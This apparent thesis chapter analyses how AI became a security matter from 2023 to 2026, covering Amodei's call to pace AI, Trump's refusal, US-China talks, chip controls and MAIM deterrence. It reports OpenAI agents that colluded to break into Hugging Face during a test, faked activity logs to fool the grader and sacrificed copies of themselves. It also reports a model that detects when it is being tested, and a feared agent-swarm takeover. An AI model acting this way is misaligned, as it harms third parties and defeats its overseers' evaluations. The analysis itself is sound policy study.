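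Much of what governments set up in 2023 remained in place after the reversal. The British and American institutes continued under new names. Bengio's report, which Sunak had commissioned for one summit, became a series. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which legislators had strengthened during the alarm of 2023, took effect in August 2025, six months after Vance's speech.

A sceptic can reply that these institutions survived because they are harmless. The British institute tests models with the companies' permission and cannot legally keep a dangerous one off the market. By Sears's standard, these institutions may still be failures, even if they produce many reports.

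That may turn out to be right, but it leaves out how much the institutions changed what governments can know. In 2016 American officials had to rely on outside researchers for their view that the danger was decades away. Since 2023 some governments have employed people who can test a new model themselves and tell a minister what it can do.

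## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and its rejection

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development, and President Trump refused. Their companies had carried on when campaigners asked for a pause in March 2023. Few earlier speakers had been better placed to persuade. The company heads built the technology, could point to a recent accident, and warned that something much worse could happen within a year.

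### The attack on Hugging Face

The accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, its own test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the AI agents began communicating through a software store they could all reach. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. They then altered the records of their activity to fool the automated grader. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

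The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it reached people whom years of talk about extinction had not. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion from that September, the writer Jasmine Sun said this was partly because much of the public was already angry about data centres.

Many people inside the companies were worried too. In *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development.

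### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, after working at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares vested, so he no longer gained anything by talking up the company's value.

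Coxon's colleagues could confirm or deny his claim about what AI developers believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed it and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk. These statements are good evidence that the developers were sincere, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, since a figure like Hubinger's is a personal judgement.

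A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". On 10 September Trump, who was leaving Dallas, dismissed fears of extinction outright.

### What Amodei asked for

Two days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

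He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
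2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who make such agreements may break antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a waiver. He thought regulation of all the leading American companies would work best, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.
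3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Meanwhile the United States would tighten its limits on selling chips to China and on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believed that researchers working with the models of 2026 could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

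The call mixed threat-based and risk-based securitisation. Amodei described a disaster that could be months away, but he mostly asked for inspections and standards, which are precautions. A full pause would be an extraordinary measure, but he made it the last in a series of steps, one that governments might never reach. An official could have accepted the evaluators without believing that AI threatened anyone's survival.

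Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Musk did not endorse any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities from the public is much less than Amodei wanted, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its release.

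### Washington's answer

On 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, reporters asked Trump about the proposed slowdown. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen.

Trump went further on Monday. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) quotes posts in which he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". In a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump called the fears about AI a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. Vice-President JD Vance thought it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation,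 and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse".

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that hinder newer rivals. It also quotes Sacks, who wrote that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they should stop pretending to be purely altruistic when a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims.

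Congress neither accepted nor rejected the call. Its leaders thought something should be done, but they were divided and had no firm plans, and midterm elections were seven weeks away. Some members proposed bills later that autumn.

### Beijing, Europe and the United Nations

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had made this response likely by asking in the same essay for both China's cooperation and tighter limits on its chips.

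The New Indian Express explains the difficulty using a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two countries decide whether to race or pause. In the case closest to Amodei's essay, the leading country pauses and the other sprints to catch up. Amodei proposed holding China back with export controls. But in the model, the trailing country stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not make it more afraid. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on ways to share evidence of the danger. A two-player model cannot settle what Beijing would do, but this one suggests that he should have spent more of the essay on sharing evidence.

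*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. They were rejecting a stronger measure than Amodei had proposed. Twenty-two leaders, including Germany's Friedrich Merz, Spain's Pedro Sánchez and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. They wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and possibly a UN institution to set standards. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

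Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. According to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in Global Times, Emmanuel Macron called for stronger checks on AI models and also said that France would join the race to build them.

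Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei now spoke of "a risk to humanity as a whole" and asked for common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain, France and China supported more regulation or cooperation in some form, while the United States opposed a global regulator. Digi24's *SUA resping „controlului global” al inteligenței artificiale* reports that Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, thought the other countries could achieve only limited results without the United States, where many of the laboratories are.

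### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping came to Washington that same week. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi sounded more cautious. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

According to the White House summary quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, but neither leader agreed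 to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. The US government had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting.

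### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed an accord with him. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Trump called them "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line suggesting that it might "make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

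*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is fair, but Trump had said two weeks earlier that AI needed no guardrail except himself, and he now endorsed outside audits, the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the companies least. He also repeated that whoever won the technology would win, and ordered federal agencies to call it "super intelligence."

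### Inside the companies

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after it found that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking. That reason is unrelated to Amodei's essay, so the pause is not evidence that he persuaded the company. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

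Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build later models for 14 days, except in safety work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

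Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called for laws based on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He had got part of what he asked for in September:

| What Amodei asked for | What had happened by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every leading company | Anthropic had begun working with them, OpenAI had promised to, and six companies had accepted outside auditors in the accord |
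| Limits on the pace of development in democratic countries | No federal law, though Anthropic had delayed its own next model |
| Coordination with China | A dialogue, an agreed channel for incidents and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions |

### Why the president refused

The Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions made acceptance more likely here than in most earlier cases. On 14 September, Hanania wrote in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that it would be surprising if these events did not lead to some kind of slowdown, so the refusal was not obvious in advance. It shows that expertise, a recent accident and a near date are not enough to persuade every audience, though one refusal does not prove the conditions wrong.

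Åtland and Ven Bruusgaard's explanation, that leaders ignore people they do not already trust, fits Amodei quite well. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and in June the government banned two of them for a couple of weeks. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, spoke with the president by phone two days after the essay came out. But the explanation fits Altman and Musk badly. Both were at a White House dinner on 24 September, and neither seems to have changed Trump's mind.

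Trump gave rivalry with China as his main reason, and the worry has some substance. Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down alone, the extra year or two he wanted could use up the whole lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before the call to slow down, argues that safety rules cost too little to affect the race, because the United States had about ten times China's computing power. That is a good argument for audits and testing, but not for a year-long slowdown.

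Even so, rivalry with China cannot be the whole explanation. A president who believed the warning and only feared losing to China would have had a strong reason to ask Xi for limits on both sides. Trump met Xi within two weeks, but announced beforehand that he wanted no change. He may have thought nobody could verify a Chinese promise, but he also kept saying the dangers would not happen, and the simplest reading is that he did not believe in them.

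Suspicion of the companies' motives probably mattered less. Coxon had given up his shares, and Trump dismissed the fear of extinction two days after Coxon's resignation and two days before Amodei's essay. The accusations also contradict one another. Sacks thought regulation would protect the established companies, while Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This suggests that the two men objected to regulation first and looked for the motive afterwards.

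A slowdown carried a large economic risk. Spending on AI accounted for much of the economic growth in Trump's second term, and share prices slipped on the Monday after the essay. But a slowdown also had electoral appeal, because more Americans favoured one than opposed it and many voters disliked data centres. The election may help explain why Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote.

Rivalry, disbelief and money all pushed Trump to reject the call, so this episode alone can't show how much each contributed. Another president might have decided differently on the same evidence. Memos from his advisers between 8 and 14 September would help, particularly if they showed whether anyone had told him that the companies' fears were well founded. The 22 leaders who signed the call for control are a partial comparison, because they accepted a similar warning but most of them had no leading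 AI company to lose.

### Whether he was right to refuse

Many critics thought the call deserved to fail because the people making it stood to gain. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the proposed rules would depend on institutions tied to Anthropic and its investors. The American Conservative gives more evidence for this argument. METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. New companies would struggle to meet requirements that a rich company could easily afford.

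Other critics called the proposal vague. The New Indian Express compares a limit on recursive self-improvement with earlier arms control. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

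Both complaints are partly valid objections to particular remedies. A government has good reason to be careful about letting competitors agree on how fast to innovate, and evaluators should not depend on money from the companies they inspect. But these are reasons to have a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. They don't show that the danger is a hoax, because people can profit from a true warning, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face.

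Some of Amodei's harshest critics wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers an unregulated race the worst possible arrangement and objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic prepares to sell shares. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

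The charge of vagueness also weakened in November, when Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model could help build the next one. An inspector inside the company could check that against a calendar, but one outside could not. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticized the new plan on other grounds, saying that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

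Sacks's advice to slow down without permission is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But their pauses were short, and competitors kept working. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Liability might restrain companies that fear a lawsuit, but a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

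Amodei's most specific claim is that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet sometime between March and September 2027. If no such attack happens by the end of that period, his critics will probably count it against him. But he wrote only that a swarm could be capable of it, so a controlled test of what the agents can do would be a fairer check.

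## Advocates' use of national security arguments, and the measures governments adopted

Long before Trump cited rivalry with China to reject a slowdown, some people who feared AI had begun to use national security arguments. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May 2023. Less than two years later, he co-wrote a strategy paper that urged governments to view AI "through a national security lens". He still feared extinction, but now asked governments to protect their own countries.

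The choice of audience explains part of this change. One participant in a 2024 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's essay thought there was too much political opposition to any sensible action, and hoped that national security officials had enough influence with Republicans to overcome it. In the March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht suspected that safety advocates were also using national security to win over Republicans, who had little interest in regulating a commercial product but might want a strategic capability to be safe and reliable.

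Advocates can also be sincere when they make the national security argument. An AI model that helps terrorists make a virus or shut down a power grid endangers a nation as well as humanity, and security agencies already exist to prevent such attacks. Loss of control over AI is harder to present as a national security threat, because it can happen without an enemy.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

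In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argues from military power, using the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent AI to do the work of billions of scientists and fit decades of military research into a few years. A country that led by one to three years might then defeat any rival as easily as the coalition defeated Iraq, and perhaps destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

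He thought China could catch up. It could already make adequate chips, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected Chinese spies to steal the rest of what it needed, because American companies guarded their secrets so badly.

He considered a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see the advantage of getting it first, and a country that broke the treaty might gain a permanent lead within months. He therefore saw a long American lead as the main hope for safety, since the United States could use part of it to delay for, say, six months while researchers made sure they could control the technology.

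In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to spend trillions of dollars. He argued that companies could not keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command that much power. He compared the change he expected to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid-19 to shutting down the country within weeks. He called his forecast a prediction rather than a recommendation, although he also called the project the only sane option.

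Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny before concluding that such AI was imminent. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about fast progress and military value, but disputes that they lead to a government takeover.

The weakest step is the plan to use the lead to slow down. Officials who have just won a race for national survival would have to stop racing while their rival is still behind them. The lead would also have to be long enough to allow this, and Amodei's estimate of November 2026 leaves little room for that.

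### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treated AI as a matter of national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they opposed a race. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company with a military contract. The paper listed three threats to a nation: rival states, terrorists, and AI that escapes human control.

Hendrycks and colleagues were particularly worried about AI that does AI research without people. A company might make 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, the company would do a decade of research in a year. They thought that running this process at full speed would probably cause people to lose control of it, and they feared that officials would accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than fall behind a rival.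 By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton had set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

They rejected three existing strategies. They argued that leaving companies alone would let terrorists obtain dangerous models. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that the other side had stopped. An American project to build superintelligence first would be visible to satellites, and China would try to stop it before it succeeded.

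Their own proposal follows from China's position in that last case. If the Americans lost control of their AI, everyone in China might die. If they kept control, they could dominate China. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that wanted to stop a rival's project could take increasingly severe steps:

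1. Spy on the developers' messages, phones and offices.
2. Secretly corrupt a training run, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Openly attack a data centre's power or cooling through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres would be hard to defend. Burying a large one would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get inside. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted both sides to stay vulnerable, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972. They also wanted governments to build data centres far from cities, tell each other what would provoke an attack, and admit inspectors so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running chatbots. They hoped this would delay superintelligence and give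 states time to develop better ways of checking on each other.

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both appealed to the survival of nations, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the AI race, while Hendrycks wanted every country to be afraid to try. Making the nation the referent object, or the thing to be protected, therefore does not by itself lead to a race.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, after deciding from intelligence reports which of many training runs was too dangerous. A mistake could start a war. The threat also deters only leaders who believe that superintelligence is possible and that a rival would fight over it.

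Hendrycks and colleagues thought MAIM already described relations between the great powers. By the autumn of 2026, however, AI systems were helping American companies build the next generation of AI, and there was no public evidence that China had sabotaged the work. Any undetected sabotage had not stopped the companies.

### The case against the national argument

The critic who applied Sears's thesis to "Situational Awareness" used history to explain how the essay could create the race it described. Officials who believe that national survival depends on being ahead keep racing even when they have no competitor. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead. The critic also feared a war before anyone finished building superintelligence, because a nuclear power that expected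 to lose its deterrent might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues later based their plan on much the same danger.

He also argued that a pause might be easier than Aschenbrenner assumed. If only a determined government could afford to build superintelligence, governments could delay it by not funding it. This argument is much less convincing now that private investors have supplied hundreds of billions of dollars without waiting for a government project.

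That spending also complicates his main claim. Companies were competing to build more powerful AI for commercial reasons, so national security arguments did not start the race, though they probably made it harder to stop. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological primacy as a security imperative. Trump's reasons in September 2026 fit this argument well, although he would have known about rivalry with China without AI safety advocates.

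Leicht objected that advocates were treating a political choice as a certainty. He used "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. On his scale of securitisation, aircraft carriers are at one end and consumer electronics are near the other.

In March 2025 Leicht saw little sign that the United States was moving along this scale. Defence contracts for AI were small, and the Pentagon had not hired leading researchers or bought chips in large numbers. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht thought this made sense, because private investors were already paying for AI development and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out of it.

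Many policy papers assumed that the security agencies would soon take over. Leicht warned that this assumption could become self-fulfilling, as think tanks rewrote their proposals to suit the expected policy and funders supported them. He noticed that many of those predicting this stood to gain from it. Established AI companies could use government security requirements to shut out newcomers, and defence contractors could win business.

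He feared most for public debate, because if officials can say that the important facts are secret, outside experts cannot contradict them and voters cannot judge them. He also expected more international conflict, less competition between American companies, and more careless racing, and thought all this would be very hard to reverse.

### When protecting one country protects others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a position between these camps, arguing that the effect of a national measure depends more on what danger the government fears than on whom the measure is meant to protect. A government worried that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon might tighten the screening of DNA orders and tell developers to limit what their models can do in biology. These steps would also protect its neighbours, and other governments might take them for equally selfish reasons. A government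 that mainly fears a rival will get ahead is more likely to build military AI and take fewer precautions.

Some measures protect against both rival states and terrorists. If the US government requires companies to guard their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal.

Their historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention. They write that states first dismantled their own programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. That describes Nixon's 1969 decision fairly well, but not the secret Soviet programme. American officials also saw little use for biological weapons, whereas no great power sees AI that way. The example shows that national interest can lead a state to begin cooperating, but it gives little reason to expect rivals to follow.

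### Chip export controls

The oldest government measure is the US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China. When the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, tightened the October 2022 rules a year later, it cited China's military use of AI and other technologies. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for close allies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

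The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

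BIS restricted this practice on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Elon Musk's xAI built a cluster with 100,000 of them in 2024, so the limit is far too low for training a leading model.

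The rule closes some other gaps. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says it also applies when a data centre trains models for companies from the listed countries. Owners of chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if they start renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calls the rule the administration's most significant effort to control AI exports, but adds that BIS will consider each licence application on its merits. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how many licences BIS grants.

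Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Amodei all supported chip controls but did not originate them. The October 2022 restrictions came before ChatGPT and well before their papers. The November rule followed Amodei's September essay, but the timing is weak evidence of influence because BIS had already backed a bill to let it regulate remote access. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Any evidence that advocates influenced the decision would be in those agencies' memos.

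The controls restrain AI development in China but don't limit how fast American companies can go. They could lengthen the American lead, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but they don't make anyone use that lead to work on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to track every advanced chip as governments track enriched uranium, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. The November rule instead depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it mainly affects China.

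### Screening models before release

In response to the danger of hacking, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that brought intelligence agencies into the testing of AI models. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports growing fears in Washington about powerful new systems such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these steps to create a compulsory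 licence, and it does not mention biological weapons, extinction or loss of control.

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May and invited company heads to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks objected overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Twelve days later he signed an order whose stated aims included "global AI dominance", so he used the same rivalry to justify both decisions.

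Sacks's remark suggests that advocates had some influence, but the contents of the order suggest that concern about hacking mattered more. The Treasury consulted banks, which are obvious targets for hackers, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic probably influenced the government more by building Mythos than by warning about AI.

The order restrains AI companies very little. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot block a release. TVW contrasts this voluntary screening with a strict industry-wide mandate. A participating company might lose a month, and Trump also promised in the order to get the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly".

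The executive order was still a change of direction. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct action on the national security implications of advanced models. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) says the voluntary process may create new expectations about how companies deal with security agencies.

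The clearinghouse is a good example of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's point. When American officials get a flaw in widely used software fixed, they also protect users in other countries. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret.

### The institutes' new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

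British ministers moved their institute towards security, while Lutnick put "innovation" in the American institute's name and treated some talk of security as a pretext. Leicht's earlier joke about the pressure to follow the trend, "Quick, rename the safety institute!", fits the British change better than the American one.

There is no good evidence that advocates asked for either institute's new name. The new names may have helped the institutes survive under governments that disliked the word "safety", but only internal documents could confirm that. Neither renaming restrained or accelerated AI development much, since both institutes went on testing models with the companies' consent. Reuters reports that in May 2026 the American centre announced testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, though the details later disappeared from its website.

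### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, a month before the new American rule. AsiaOne reported that the draft list covered 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt.

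China's commerce ministry said its draft export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Rivalry with the United States is an equally plausible motive, since the controls would help China keep its best technology at home. No public evidence connects the draft with the scientists who warn about loss of control. The controls could slow the spread of Chinese AI abroad, but they would not limit what Chinese companies build in China.

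### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that use national security arguments can come into conflict with the government over military use of their technology, as Anthropic did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported chip controls and supplied AI models to the US armed forces. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the Pentagon be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop limits on their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human control.

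Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended most of the measures. In June the government briefly banned two of the company's models, which shows that officials could act against a model when they wanted to, even though that month's order made screening voluntary.

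In February, officials described the threat as a supplier that might restrict the armed forces. The measure targeted Anthropic, one of the companies that had warned most about AI, and its purpose was to remove limits on the use of AI rather than add any. This supports the fear that safety will come second once a government regards AI as a military asset. But the dispute was partly an ordinary one over a contract, and Anthropic could still challenge the government in open court.

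### How Leicht's judgement held up

Leicht's description of 2025 looks correct. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts in "Situational Awareness" with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions he checked were fulfilled or on course, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry to build superintelligence. Dubach calls these results provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

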